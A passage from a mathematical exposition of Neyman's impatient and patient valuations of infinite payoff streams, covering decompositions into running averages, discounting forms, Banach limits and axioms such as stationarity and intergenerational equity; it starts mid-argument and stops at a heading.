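The coefficient n(w_n − w_{n+1}) is the share of the n-period average. The shares are non-negative, and they add up to 1 because every average gives the perpetuity of 1 the value 1. Every impatient valuation is thus an average of n-period averages. For the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

| Average | Fall in weight, w_n − w_{n+1} | Share, n(w_n − w_{n+1}) | Adds to period 1 | Adds to period 2 | Adds to period 3 |
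|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| u_2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| u_3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A bar chart of the weights never rises from left to right. Cutting it horizontally at the top of each bar divides it into rectangles that all begin at period 1. The rectangle that ends at period n has width n and height w_n − w_{n+1}, and its area is the share of u_n. If a later bar were taller than an earlier one, some of the rectangles would not reach back to period 1.

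The shares are unique because the weight can fall after period n only if u_n is part of the blend. So u_n is not a blend of two other impatient valuations. The n-period averages are therefore the extreme points of the set of impatient valuations, like the corners of a triangle.

The decomposition is older than Neyman's article. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, used it for payoffs with non-increasing weights. Statisticians also use it for probabilities. *Estimation of a Discrete Monotone Distribution* (2009) expresses any distribution whose probabilities never increase as a mixture of uniform distributions. It also gives a bound that becomes w_t ≤ 1/t for payoff weights. The bound holds because the first t weights are each at least w_t and sum to at most 1. An impatient valuation can therefore give period 100 at most 1 percent of the total weight, and the 100-period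 average gives it exactly 1 percent.

The decomposition also gives another way to read the time value of money principle. Since u_n(g) ≥ u_n(h) exactly when the running total of g is at least that of h after period n, the principle ranks g at least as high as h exactly when every n-period average does. So if the running total of g never falls behind that of h, everyone with an impatient valuation agrees that g is at least as good as h. If it falls behind after some period n, someone who judges by the n-period average prefers h.

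For someone who discounts at rate r, the share of u_n is n·r²(1 − r)^(n−1). At a rate of 1 percent, the averages over 99 and 100 periods have the largest shares. The mean length, weighted by share, is 199 periods, and averages over ten periods or fewer together account for about 0.5 percent.

The averages over fewer than N periods have a combined share of at most (N − 1)w_1, so when w_1 is small, a stream's value depends almost entirely on its long averages. Suppose payoffs are between 0 and 1 and a stream averages at least 0.6 over every horizon of 50 periods or more. If w_1 is at most 0.001, the short averages have a share of at most 0.049, so the stream is worth at least 0.951 × 0.6, or about 0.57. Neyman proves a lemma of this kind in his 2026 paper, and the argument applies to every impatient valuation with a small first weight.

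The decomposition fails if weights can increase. One of Renault's examples uses the alternating stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The stream is worth 1 if the first 100 odd periods each have a weight of 0.01, and 0 if the first 100 even periods have those weights instead, even though no weight exceeds 0.01 in either case. If weights never increase and are at most 0.01, the decomposition puts the value between 0.5 and 0.505.

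Renault defines the impatience of a weighting as the sum of the absolute changes from each weight to the next. This sum equals w_1 if the weights never increase, but it is 1.99 for the weighting on odd periods. His term therefore differs in meaning from Neyman's, under which both weightings make the distant future negligible.

Neyman states without proof that, in continuous time, an impatient valuation is an integral of payoffs multiplied by a non-increasing weight function. Khlopin (2015), in *On asymptotic value for dynamic games with saddle point*, mentions the corresponding decomposition into averages from time 0 to T.

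### Common forms of discounting

Most formulas that economists use for weighting time periods belong to this class. A convenient way to compare them is the local discount factor w_{t+1}/w_t, the number of units in period t that are worth as much as one unit in period t + 1. In an impatient valuation, this factor is never above 1.

| Form | Weight on period t | Local discount factor |
|---|---|---|
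| n-period average | 1/n up to period n, then 0 | 1 before period n, then 0 |
| Exponential discounting | r(1 − r)^(t−1) | 1 − r in every period |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | proportional to 1, bδ, bδ², ... | bδ once, then δ |
| Power law | c/t^α with α above 1 | (t/(t + 1))^α, rising towards 1 |
| Mixture of discount rates | average of r(1 − r)^(t−1) over several rates | rising towards 1 minus the lowest rate |

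Exponential discounting has a constant local factor, and adding an axiom called stationarity would single it out among impatient valuations. Section 2.6 of the 2023 article misprints the exponential weights as r(1 − r)^t, which sum to 1 − r instead of 1.

Economists use quasi-hyperbolic weights to model people who give extra weight to the present. The weights are proportional to 1, bδ, bδ² and so on, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and b is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of every period after the first. With b = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, they are proportional to 1, 0.63, 0.567 and so on, and dividing by their sum of 7.3 gives 0.137, 0.086, 0.078 and so on. A person with these weights prefers 10 in period 1 to 12 in period 2, because 0.63 × 12 is only 7.56. They also prefer 12 in period 6 to 10 in period 5, because period 6 has 0.9 times the weight of period 5, and 0.9 ×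 12 is 10.8.

If they still weigh time the same way when period 5 arrives, they will change their mind and take the 10. The weights still qualify, because a valuation describes how someone ranks streams at one date and implies nothing about their ranking at a later one.

Power-law weights fall quickly at first and then very slowly. With α = 2, the constant c is about 0.61, and the first three weights are 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07. The share of the weight that comes after period 1,000 is less than 0.1 percent with α = 2 and about 47 percent with α = 1.1.

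At α = 1 the formula fails because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight after those, and so on. No positive constant c can therefore make the weights add up to 1. The hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), which psychologists often fit to choices over short delays, has the same problem over an infinite future. One can cut either formula off at a fixed date and rescale the weights, but the result depends on the date chosen.

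### Mixtures of discount rates

Suppose two partners have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and they value a stream at the average of their two valuations. The first four weights are 0.300, 0.170, 0.103 and 0.068. The local discount factor rises from 0.57 to 0.61 to 0.66 and approaches 0.9, although each partner's own factor is constant.

The joint factor rises because each weight is the sum of the two partners' contributions, and the contribution of the partner with the higher rate shrinks faster. The partner with the lower rate contributes 0.05 of the 0.30 on period 1, or 17 percent, then 26 percent of the weight on period 2 and 39 percent on period 3. The joint factor in each period is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by the two partners' shares in that period, so it moves towards 0.9. The same reasoning applies to any number of rates, so the local factor of a mixture never decreases.

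The result depends on how the partners average. They could instead average their discount factors for each date, which are 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... and 1, 0.9, 0.81, ..., and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. The local factor would then start at 0.7 rather than 0.57. This method gives five-sixths of the total weight to the partner with the lower discount rate, because that partner's factors add up to 10 and the other's add up to only 2. Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier, whom Neyman cites in the 2026 paper, advocated declining discount rates derived by averaging discount factors over uncertain rates.

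The quasi-hyperbolic weights above are also a mixture, with 4 percent on a valuation that counts only period 1 and 96 percent on ordinary discounting at 10 percent. Power-law weights mix a continuous range of discount rates that reaches down to zero, so their local factor approaches 1.

But many impatient valuations are not mixtures of discount rates. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have local factors of 0.6, 0.67 and then 0, and the local factors of a mixture cannot fall like this. Mixtures also cannot represent someone who cares almost equally about each of the next ten years and much less about the years after that, as a tenant with a ten-year lease might.

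A rising local factor does not guarantee that the weights are a mixture of discount rates either. Suppose the factors are 0.5, 0.5 and then 0.9 for ever. In a mixture of two or more rates, the lower rates gain influence between the first period and the second, so the factor must rise. If it stays at 0.5, the mixture has only one rate, and the factor can never reach 0.9. A decision maker who is unsure of the discount rate and considers only mixtures of possible rates therefore leaves out many weight patterns that satisfy all of Neyman's conditions.

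## Patient valuations and mixtures of near and far

A limit of impatient valuations need not be impatient. The n-period average u_n gives each of the first n periods a weight of 1/n, so the weight on period 1 falls from 0.1 under u_10 to one millionth under u_1,000,000. The value of **1**_{>100}, the stream that pays 1 in every period after the first hundred, rises from 0 under u_100 to 0.9999 under u_1,000,000. A limit of these averages would have to give every period zero weight and still value the perpetuity of 1 at 1. No sequence of weights can do this, because zeros add up to zero. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) gives the same observation as a reason why ordinary weights cannot treat all periods equally.

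The same difficulty arises for the discounted valuations u_r as r falls to zero. The limit is easy to find for streams whose payoffs settle down. For example, both u_n and u_r approach 4 for the stream (0, 3, 4, 4, 4, ...). It is harder to extend this limit to streams that never settle down.

Neyman calls a valuation u patient if u(**1**_{>n}) = 1 for every n, meaning that delaying the start of a perpetuity by n periods does not lower its value. Checking one n is enough. For example, if u(**1**_{>5}) = 1, the first five periods have total weight zero. Period 1 then has zero weight, and by the time value of money principle, no later period can have more. A patient decision maker is therefore indifferent to any change in finitely many payoffs, even a loss of 1,000 in each of the first million periods.

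### Bounds from the running averages

The running averages of a stream g are u_1(g), u_2(g), u_3(g) and so on. Their upper limit is the smallest number L such that, for every ε > 0, the averages eventually stay below L + ε. Their lower limit is the largest number K such that, for every ε > 0, the averages eventually stay above K − ε. By Theorem 2 of the 2023 article, a function u on bounded streams is a patient valuation if and only if it is linear and u(g) lies between these two limits for every g.

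To prove that a patient valuation respects these bounds, suppose that the payoffs in g lie between −K and K:

1. Choose a margin ε. From some period n onwards, the running averages of g stay below L + ε.
2. Let h be the stream that pays K + ε in each of the first n periods and L + ε in every later period. Its running total is ahead of that of g for the first n periods, because no payoff in g exceeds K. After any later period s, the running total of h is at least s(L + ε), since K is at least L, and that of g is below s(L + ε). So h never falls behind, and u(h) ≥ u(g).
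3. Since u ignores the first n periods, u(h) = L + ε. Hence u(g) ≤ L + ε for every margin ε, and so u(g) ≤ L.
4. The same argument applied to −g gives the lower bound.

For the converse, let u be a linear function within the bounds. The running averages of the perpetuity of 1 all equal 1, and those of **1**_{>n} approach 1, so u equals 1 on both streams. If the running total of g is never below that of h, the running averages of g − h are never negative. Their lower limit is then at least zero, so u(g − h) ≥ 0 and u(g) ≥ u(h).

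Step 2 needs the full time-value-of-money principle. The rule that more is never worse would only place u(g) between the lower and upper limits of the payoffs themselves. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) those limits are 0 and 1, while the running averages approach 0.5.

A patient valuation also stays the same when the whole stream shifts by one period. If we subtract (g_2, g_3, g_4, ...) from (g_1, g_2, g_3, ...), the differences over the first n periods add up to g_1 − g_{n+1}. This sum is never more than 2K in size, so the average difference shrinks to zero. A Banach limit is a linear function that is unchanged by such a shift and lies between the lower and upper limits of the payoffs. Patient valuations are thus a special kind of Banach limit, as Nakamura (2025) points out in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*.

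Nakamura reaches the same class of functions without assuming that earlier accumulation is never worse. He assumes that exchanging the payoffs of finitely many generations makes no difference, and that a stream is strictly better if it pays more by some fixed amount in every period. He also assumes continuity and additivity. His last axiom concerns streams in which every payoff after period T is replaced by the average of the first T payoffs. If this version of g is at least as good as that of h for all large T, then g itself must be at least as good as h. Avoiding the accumulation assumption matters when payoffs are utilities, because the argument from costless saving then fails. Someone who shares Ramsey and Sidgwick's view of time can instead reach patient valuations from Nakamura's axioms, although the last one already gives averages a special role.

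### Agreement and disagreement

All patient valuations assign the same value to a stream whose running averages converge, because the two bounds coincide. They assign 0.5 to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). They assign 0 to a stream that pays 1 in each period whose number is a perfect square and 0 in all others, although the payments never stop. After 10,000 periods this stream has paid 100 times, an average of 0.01, and the average tends to 0.

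They disagree when the averages keep swinging. In his 2026 paper, Neyman uses a stream made of ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s, in which the nth block starts in period n^n:

| Periods | Payoff in each period | Running average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 26 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 27 to 255 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 256 to 3,124 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3,125 to 46,655 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 46,656 to 823,542 | 0 | 0.05 |

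Each block is so much longer than everything before it that the average at its end depends almost entirely on that block. The lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1, so Theorem 2 allows any value in between.

The amount of disagreement can also depend on how one approaches the limit. Nakamura shows that, as the discount rate falls to zero, discounted values end up between the same two bounds as the running averages. The discounted values may cover much less of that range. Consider a stream that pays 1 in period 1, periods 4 to 7, periods 16 to 31 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Its running averages swing between about 1/3 and 2/3. Its discounted values stay within 0.003 of 0.5 once the rate is small enough, because discounting spreads its weight smoothly over several blocks, while a running average can stop abruptly at the end of one.

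### Why both bounds are attainable

Patient valuations reach both bounds in Theorem 2, so the bounds cannot be tightened. By Lemma 2, for every bounded stream g, some patient valuation gives g the upper limit of its running averages and another gives it the lower limit.

The proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem. Let p(h) be the upper limit of the running averages of any stream h. The upper limit of a sum is never more than the sum of the upper limits, so p(g + h) ≤ p(g) + p(h). Multiplying a stream by a positive number multiplies p by that number. Let φ be the function defined only on the multiples of g by φ(θg) = θ·p(g) for every real number θ. This function is linear and never exceeds p. We can then use the theorem to extend φ to all bounded streams while keeping it linear and never above p.

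The extension adds one new stream h at a time. Suppose φ already has values on some collection of streams that contains all sums and multiples of its members. The new value c = φ(h) has to satisfy

φ(x) − p(x − h) ≤ c ≤ p(y + h) − φ(y)

for all x and y in the collection. There is always room for such a c, because φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y) ≤ p(x + y) ≤ p(x − h) + p(y + h). Once c is fixed, linearity determines the value of every new combination.

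The extended function is at most p everywhere. Applying this bound to −h shows that the function is also never below the lower limit, so by Theorem 2 it is a patient valuation. It gives g the value p(g). Starting from −g instead produces a patient valuation that gives g the lower limit. Weighted averages of the two valuations give every value in between, so patient valuations can give the stream in the table any value from 0 to 1, inclusive.

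Choosing c is easy, since one can always take the lowest value that the inequality allows. But there are too many bounded streams to reach them all by adding one after another in a list, even an endless one. The general theorem therefore uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that the streams can be put in a suitable order without specifying one. The proof therefore shows that the valuations exist, but not how to calculate them.

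### Zero weight on every period is not enough

For an impatient decision maker, comparing neighbouring periods is enough to establish the whole time value of money principle. Lemma 3 shows that this is not enough when the distant future keeps its value. A function can be linear, assign the value 1 to the perpetuity of 1, never fall when payoffs rise, and give each period zero weight, yet still violate the principle.

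For example, applying a patient valuation u to the even periods alone gives h the value u(h_2, h_4, h_6, ...). Then (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) has value 1 and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has value 0. But the running total of the second stream is never below that of the first, so the principle requires the second to be valued at least as highly. Comparing single periods does not reveal the problem, because a payoff of 1 in any one period has value 0.

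Neyman's own construction gives the odd and even periods half the weight each, so it values both of these streams at 0.5. Let g be the stream in the table, let u be a patient valuation that gives it 0, and let v be one that gives it 1. Define

w(h) = ½·u(h_1, h_3, h_5, ...) + ½·v(h_2, h_4, h_6, ...)

The stream h = (g_1, −g_1, g_2, −g_2, ...) starts (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, ...) and resembles a series of interest-free loans, each repaid after one period. Its running total, g_1, 0, g_2, 0, ..., is never negative, so h should be at least as good as nothing. But w(h) = ½·0 − ½·1 = −0.5, as bad as losing 0.5 in every period. The printed proof mistakenly has u in both halves of the definition of w, which would make w(h) zero and remove the counterexample.

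Violations like these can leave a decision maker without a best policy. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who chooses in every odd period between receiving 1 now and 0 in the next period, and receiving 0 now and 1 in the next. This person spreads half of the total weight evenly over the odd periods. The other half is on the even periods, and all of it falls on the multiples of 4, all of it on the multiples of 8, and so on for every higher power of 2.

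Waiting once every four periods, to collect on the multiples of 4, gives a value of 0.75, and waiting once every eight gives 0.875. The value keeps rising towards 1 as waits become rarer, but never waiting lowers it to 0.5. Flesch and colleagues prove that no policy, even a randomised one, attains 1. They note that Neyman's results exclude this outcome for patient valuations in a finite Markov decision process.

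### Every valuation has a near part and a far part

Patient valuations turn out to be all that was missing. According to Theorem 3, a function is a valuation if and only if it is a weighted average of an impatient valuation and a patient one, where either may have all the weight. It is easy to check that such an average is a valuation, because additivity, the value of the perpetuity of 1 and the time value of money principle all survive averaging. The work lies in splitting an arbitrary valuation u:

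1. **Find the weights.** Let w_t = u(e_t), the value of 1 in period t. These weights are non-negative and never increase. The value of **1**_{>n} is 1 − (w_1 + ... + w_n), which falls as n grows but never below zero. Its limit is β = 1 − (w_1 + w_2 + ...), the distant weight, which is the part of the total weight of 1 that falls on no particular period.
2. **Split off the near part.** If β = 0, u is impatient, and if β = 1, it is patient. Otherwise, write S(g) for the sum w_1g_1 + w_2g_2 + ..., and let near(g) = S(g)/(1 − β) and far(g) = (u(g) − S(g))/β. Then u = (1 − β)·near + β·far.
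3. **Check the easy properties.** The near part is impatient by Theorem 1. The far part is linear, gives the perpetuity of 1 the value 1 and gives each single period zero weight, so it values every **1**_{>n} at 1.
4. **Move the early payoffs.** It remains to show that the far part obeys the time value of money principle. By linearity, it is enough to show that far(g) ≥ 0 whenever the running total G_s is never negative. We know that u(g) ≥ 0, but subtracting S(g) could make the result negative. So replace g by g′ = (0, ..., 0, G_k, g_{k+1}, g_{k+2}, ...), which collects the first k payoffs into a single payment in period k. The running total of g′ is still never negative, so u(g′) ≥ 0. The far part ignores changes in finitely many periods, so far(g′) = far(g).
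5. **Let k grow.** If payoffs are at most K in size, G_k is at most kK. Hence β·far(g) = u(g′) − S(g′) ≥ −K·(k·w_k + w_{k+1} + w_{k+2} + ...). The right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so far(g) ≥ 0.

The sum w_{k+1} + w_{k+2} + ... shrinks because the weights have a finite total. The term k·w_k shrinks too, as in the proof of Theorem 1, because non-increasing weights with a finite sum must fall faster than 1/k. This matters here because the payment collected in period k may grow in proportion to k. If 70 percent of the weight follows a discount rate of 3 percent, for example, 500·w_500 is only about 0.000003. (The last step of the printed proof calls the far part impatient at one point, where it should read patient.)

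The split is unique when β lies strictly between 0 and 1, because u determines the weights and the weights determine both parts. Flesch and colleagues recall a more general result that any way of distributing a total weight of 1 over sets of periods splits uniquely into ordinary weights and a part that gives each individual period zero weight. Theorem 3 adds that if the whole obeys the time value of money principle, so does each part.

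A valuation that mixes near and far can give the decision maker a reason to delay endlessly. In another example from Flesch and colleagues, the decision maker receives 1 per period until they choose to switch, 0 in the period of switching, and 1.5 per period for ever after. They give half their weight to a valuation that discounts at r = 0.5 and half to a patient one. Never switching is worth 1, and switching in period 1 is worth 1.125. Switching in period n is worth 1.25 − 1/2^(n+2), so waiting one more period is always better, as long as they eventually switch. No policy attains 1.25, but switching in period 8 comes within 0.001 of it. The only sensible aim is therefore a near-optimal policy, even though the decision maker knows exactly how they weigh time.

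### What a patient valuation describes

It is hard to see how anyone could hold a patient valuation. According to *Cutting a Cake Is Not Always a 'Piece of Cake'* (2021), a paper on fair division, nobody has found an explicit nontrivial example of a Banach limit, so one cannot calculate its value where the ordinary limit does not exist. Nakamura likewise warns that his rules may not be constructible, which limits their use. A patient person can say that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is worth 0.5 in the long run. But Wold's condition requires them to name one perpetuity that is exactly as good as the stream in the table, and they have no evident reason to choose 0.2 over 0.7. The condition is therefore much less plausible for them than for someone who discounts.

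Calculating the expected value of a random stream requires probabilities for events such as "the stream is worth more than 0.4". A valuation is measurable if these probabilities exist. Impatient valuations are measurable, and for them the expected value of a random stream equals the value of its stream of expected payoffs. Neyman notes that most patient valuations are not measurable. He states that adding an assumption such as the continuum hypothesis to the standard axioms of set theory makes it possible to prove that some patient valuation is measurable under every probability distribution and satisfies the same equality. As far as he knows, the standard axioms alone, including the axiom of choice, are not enough.

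This is often harmless. If a separate fair coin flip determines whether each payoff is 1 or 0, the running averages converge to 0.5 with probability 1, and all patient valuations agree. The problem arises when the averages have a positive probability of never converging.

Neyman replies that valuations with some distant weight serve as limit points, which describe impatient preferences that are only roughly known. He compares them to the edge of a square, since one can easily describe a point just inside the square by naming the edge point it is close to. His notion of closeness does not distinguish between patient valuations. The 2026 paper supports this reading, since it admits only impatient valuations as preferences and adds the missing limits as a separate step. One can describe each of these limits without the axiom of choice, using a non-increasing sequence of weights whose sum may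 be less than 1. The drawback of the reply is that patient valuations no longer represent anyone's considered view of the far future.

Neyman illustrates the use of limit points with an impatient decision maker who has a good idea of the interest rate between dates that are not too distant. This person knows only that interest rates in the very distant future will not be negative, but wants to give that future a substantial weight, say 30 percent. Neyman models them as having some impatient valuation close to a mixture that puts 70 percent weight on an impatient valuation and 30 percent on a patient one. He suggests that such preferences arise naturally in decisions about pollution and global warming.

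Suppose a valuation puts 70 percent of its weight on a near part that discounts at 3 percent a year, and 30 percent on the average payoff over 10,000 years. One project pays 1 a year for a century and then nothing, while another pays 0.8 a year forever. The first is worth 0.95 and the second 0.8 under discounting alone, but the mixture lowers the first to 0.67 and leaves the second at 0.8. Averaging over a million years instead changes the first project's mixed value by only 0.003, so the decision maker can choose the permanent project without deciding how far away "very distant" is.

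For the stream in the table, they would have to decide how many periods the 30 percent is averaged over. It contributes 0.28 to the stream's value if the average is over 46,655 periods, and 0.02 if it is over 823,542.

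## What further axioms single out

The conditions so far allow any non-increasing weighting of time, any patient valuation and any mixture of the two. Economists have proposed narrower criteria since the 1960s, usually without the time value of money principle. Neyman relates their axioms to his own by stating, mostly without proof, which valuations satisfy each one. In the table, w_t is the weight on period t, and β is the distant weight, which is 0 for impatient valuations and 1 for patient ones.

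| Further axiom | Valuations that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The ranking of payoffs in one period does not depend on the other periods | All |
| Stationarity: postponing two streams by one period never changes their ranking | Discounted valuations with 0 < r < 1, and all patient valuations |
| Stationarity, and the first payoff matters | Discounted valuations with 0 < r < 1 |
| Continuity period by period | Impatient valuations (β = 0) |
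| Neither the present nor the future is a dictator | Genuine mixtures (0 < β < 1) |
| Equal treatment of periods | Patient valuations (β = 1) |
| Weak Pareto: a gain in every period is an improvement | All except patient valuations (β < 1) |
| Strong Pareto: a gain in any one period is an improvement | Those with w_t > 0 for every t |
| Equal treatment and weak Pareto | None |
| Strict overtaking | None |

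### Stationarity and exponential discounting

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans published the best-known axioms for discounting. The central one is stationarity. If two streams have the same first payoff, the decision maker must rank them the same way after deleting that payoff and moving every later payoff one period earlier.

A tenant with two years left on a lease may violate the requirement that postponing two payoff streams by a year preserve their ranking. If the tenant ranks streams by their average payoff over those two years, they prefer a payoff of 2 in year 2 to a payoff of 1 in year 1. Postponing both payoffs by a year reverses the ranking, because the larger one then arrives after the lease has ended.

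For a valuation v, stationarity determines all the weights once we know the first. Let r = w_1.

1. Any stream g is as good as the perpetuity of v(g).
2. By stationarity, the two remain equally good if we postpone both by one period and pay 0 in period 1. The postponed perpetuity is worth (1 − r)v(g), since it lacks only the first payment. Hence v(0, g_1, g_2, ...) = (1 − r)v(g).
3. If g is the unit stream e_t, this equation becomes w_{t+1} = (1 − r)w_t. The weights are therefore r, r(1 − r), r(1 − r)² and so on.

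If r is positive, these weights add up to 1 and leave no weight for the distant future, so v is the discounted valuation u_r. The rate cannot be 1, because every postponed stream would then be worth nothing and the decision maker would be indifferent between them. If r is zero, every weight is zero and v is patient. All patient valuations are stationary because shifting a stream does not change its value. Koopmans excluded them with a sensitivity postulate, which requires that changing the first payoff sometimes changes a stream's value.

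A related condition, recursiveness, requires that the value of a stream depend only on its first payoff and the value of the rest. A discounted valuation satisfies this because v(g) = r·g_1 + (1 − r)·v(g_2, g_3, ...). The earlier derivation also applies under recursiveness, except that r = 1 is now possible.

Fact 8 of Neyman's article also describes mixtures of a discounted and a patient valuation as stationary, which appears to be a mistake. Suppose a decision maker gives half the weight to discounting at r = 0.5 and half to a patient valuation. An investment that costs 4 in period 1 and returns 1 in every later period is worth −1.5 under discounting and 1 under the patient valuation, so its overall value is −0.25, which is worse than nothing. Postponing it by one period halves the discounted loss to −0.75 but leaves the patient value at 1, so its overall value becomes 0.125, which is better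 than nothing.

The same happens in any mixture that puts positive weight on both the near and the far part, because delay shrinks only the near part. Stationarity therefore rules out the endless postponement that Neyman's conditions allow in Flesch and colleagues' switching example.

### Continuity and dictatorship

Peter Diamond considered two continuity axioms, and the stronger one determines whether the distant future counts. The weaker one concerns streams that are close in every period at once, and all valuations satisfy it. Under the stronger one, a sequence of bounded streams approaches g if its payoff in each period approaches g's payoff in that period, even if later periods take longer to converge.

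The tail streams **1**_{>1}, **1**_{>2}, **1**_{>3}, … approach the stream of zeros in this second sense, because the payoff in any given period is eventually 0. If the distant weight is 0.3, each of these tails is at least as good as the perpetuity of 0.3, but the stream of zeros is not. Diamond's stronger axiom rules out this jump and so leaves only impatient valuations. Peter Fishburn's convergence axiom has the same effect, because it requires that a stream which follows g for n periods and h afterwards approach g in value as n grows.

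The economist Graciela Chichilnisky considers this property a defect and, as Neyman notes, calls a closely related condition dictatorship of the present. The present is a dictator if, whenever g is better than h, bounded changes to payoffs after some sufficiently late date cannot reverse the ranking. The future is a dictator if the same is true of bounded changes to payoffs before a sufficiently late date. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes ruling out both dictatorships and characterises the criteria that remain.

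Among valuations, these are the mixtures with β strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a mixture puts 70 percent of the weight on discounting at r = 0.5 and 30 percent on a patient valuation, and compare the perpetuities of 1 and 0. We can reverse their ranking by changing only the later payoffs, to 0 in the first stream and to 3 in the second. However late the changes start, the first stream is then worth at most 0.7 and the second at least 0.9. We can also reverse the ranking by exchanging only the first hundred payoffs, which leaves the first stream worth about 0.3 and the second about 0.7.

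Chichilnisky also requires strong Pareto, which makes every w_t positive. She does not assume the time value of money principle, so her weights may rise over time. Her two bans on dictatorship do little to protect the present or the future, because the bounded changes can be as large as we like. Both bans hold even if β, the weight on the distant future, is one millionth. Someone who wants sustainability to affect decisions still has to say how large β should be.

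Separating the near future from the distant future does not require full additivity. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2022), in *An α−MaxMin Axiomatisation of Temporally-Biased Multiple Discounts*, require only that adding a perpetuity to a stream raise its value by the perpetuity's payoff. This allows the cautious decision maker who values each stream at the lower of its one-period and two-period averages. If a further axiom lets people evaluate the near and distant futures independently, a stream's value is again a weighted average of a near part and a far part, but the weight on the far part can depend on the stream.

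Suppose the weight on the far value can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and the decision maker uses whichever weight makes the stream worth less. A stream with a near value of 1 and a far value of 0.2 is worth 0.68, since the far value gets a weight of 0.4. If the near value is 0.2 and the far value is 1, the far value gets a weight of 0.1 and the stream is worth 0.28. No fixed β can produce both results. Drugeon and Ha-Huy describe Banach limits as the distant future's counterpart of exponential discounting. The derivation above gives the same parallel, with patient valuations as the case r = 0.

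### Equal treatment and the Pareto conditions

Equal treatment requires indifference between a stream and any rearrangement of finitely many of its payoffs. Every period must then have the same weight. With infinitely many periods, that weight can only be zero, so the valuation must be patient. Conversely, every patient valuation satisfies equal treatment.

No valuation can give a stream the same value under every rearrangement of infinitely many payoffs. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are rearrangements of each other and add up to the perpetuity of 1, so each would have to be worth 1/2. The stream (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and its two shifted copies are also rearrangements of each other and add up to the perpetuity of 1, so each would have to be worth 1/3. But all five streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so they are all rearrangements of one another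 and would need to have the same value.

Luc Lauwers showed, as Neyman reports, that a linear function is a patient valuation exactly when it never falls as payoffs rise, gives the perpetuity of 1 the value 1, and is unchanged by any rearrangement that moves period n to a position π(n) with π(n)/n approaching 1. Swapping every odd period with the even period after it therefore leaves the value unchanged, but moving payments by distances that grow in proportion to their dates may change it.

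Because patient valuations satisfy equal treatment, they violate weak Pareto. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) pays a positive amount in every period, but its running averages shrink to zero, so a patient valuation values it at 0. All other valuations satisfy weak Pareto because they have a positive w_1. The n-period averages violate strong Pareto, which is more demanding, because they ignore everything after period n.

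Giving up additivity or the time value of money principle would not remove this conflict, because no function that assigns a real number to every bounded stream satisfies both equal treatment and weak Pareto. Neyman cites Basu and Mitra's 2003 theorem for this, but that theorem assumes strong Pareto. The following construction proves the result for weak Pareto. Suppose some function W satisfies both conditions.

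1. **Build streams from labels.** Label each period good or bad. Let the kth good period pay 2 − 1/k and the kth bad period pay −2 + 1/k. The good payoffs are 1, 1.5, 1.67 and so on, while the bad ones are −1, −1.5, −1.67 and so on.
2. **Relabel one bad period as good.** If the first four labels are good, bad, good, bad, the payoffs are 1, −1, 1.5, −1.5. Relabelling period 2 changes them to 1, 1.5, 1.67, −1. In increasing order, −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 has become −1, 1, 1.5, 1.67, which is higher in every place. All later payoffs rise too, since each later good period moves up its list and each later bad period moves back down its own. After a rearrangement of the first four payoffs, the new stream therefore pays more in every period, so W must give it a higher number.
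3. **Make one stream for each number z between 0 and 1.** List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q_1, q_2, q_3 and so on. Let x(z) be the stream in which period n is good if q_n < z, and let y(z) be the same stream with its first bad period relabelled as good. Then W(y(z)) > W(x(z)). If z′ is larger than z, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so x(z′) has infinitely many more good periods than x(z), while y(z) has only one more. As in step 2, it follows that W(x(z′)) > W(y(z)).
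4. **Count the gaps.** Each z now has its own gap between W(x(z)) and W(y(z)), and these gaps do not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each z would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because one can list all fractions but not all real numbers.

*On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) extends Basu and Mitra's result to a Pareto condition that does not require ranking a stream higher when it improves in only finitely many periods.

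The argument applies only to rankings that have a numerical representation, which is why Svensson's complete ranking can satisfy both equal treatment and strong Pareto. One can obtain such a ranking by first placing g at least as high as h whenever rearranging finitely many of g's payoffs can make them at least as large as h's in every period. This leaves many pairs unranked, but the axiom of choice guarantees that a consistent way to rank them exists.

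Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, calls a complete, transitive ranking ethical if it satisfies equal treatment and respects Pareto improvements. He proves that no ethical ranking is measurable, so if chance determines two streams, the probability that the first is better than the second may be undefined. He concludes that nobody can describe an ethical ranking explicitly, so a planner could not use one. He also concludes that the axioms behind almost all of formal economics do not settle whether an ethical ranking exists.

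Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, give a counterexample to Zame's Theorem 1 but confirm his other results, including Theorem 2, which proves that ethical rankings are not measurable. Anyone who insists on equal treatment must therefore accept a number that ignores some universal gains, accept a complete ranking that nobody can write down, or leave some streams unranked.

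### Overtaking

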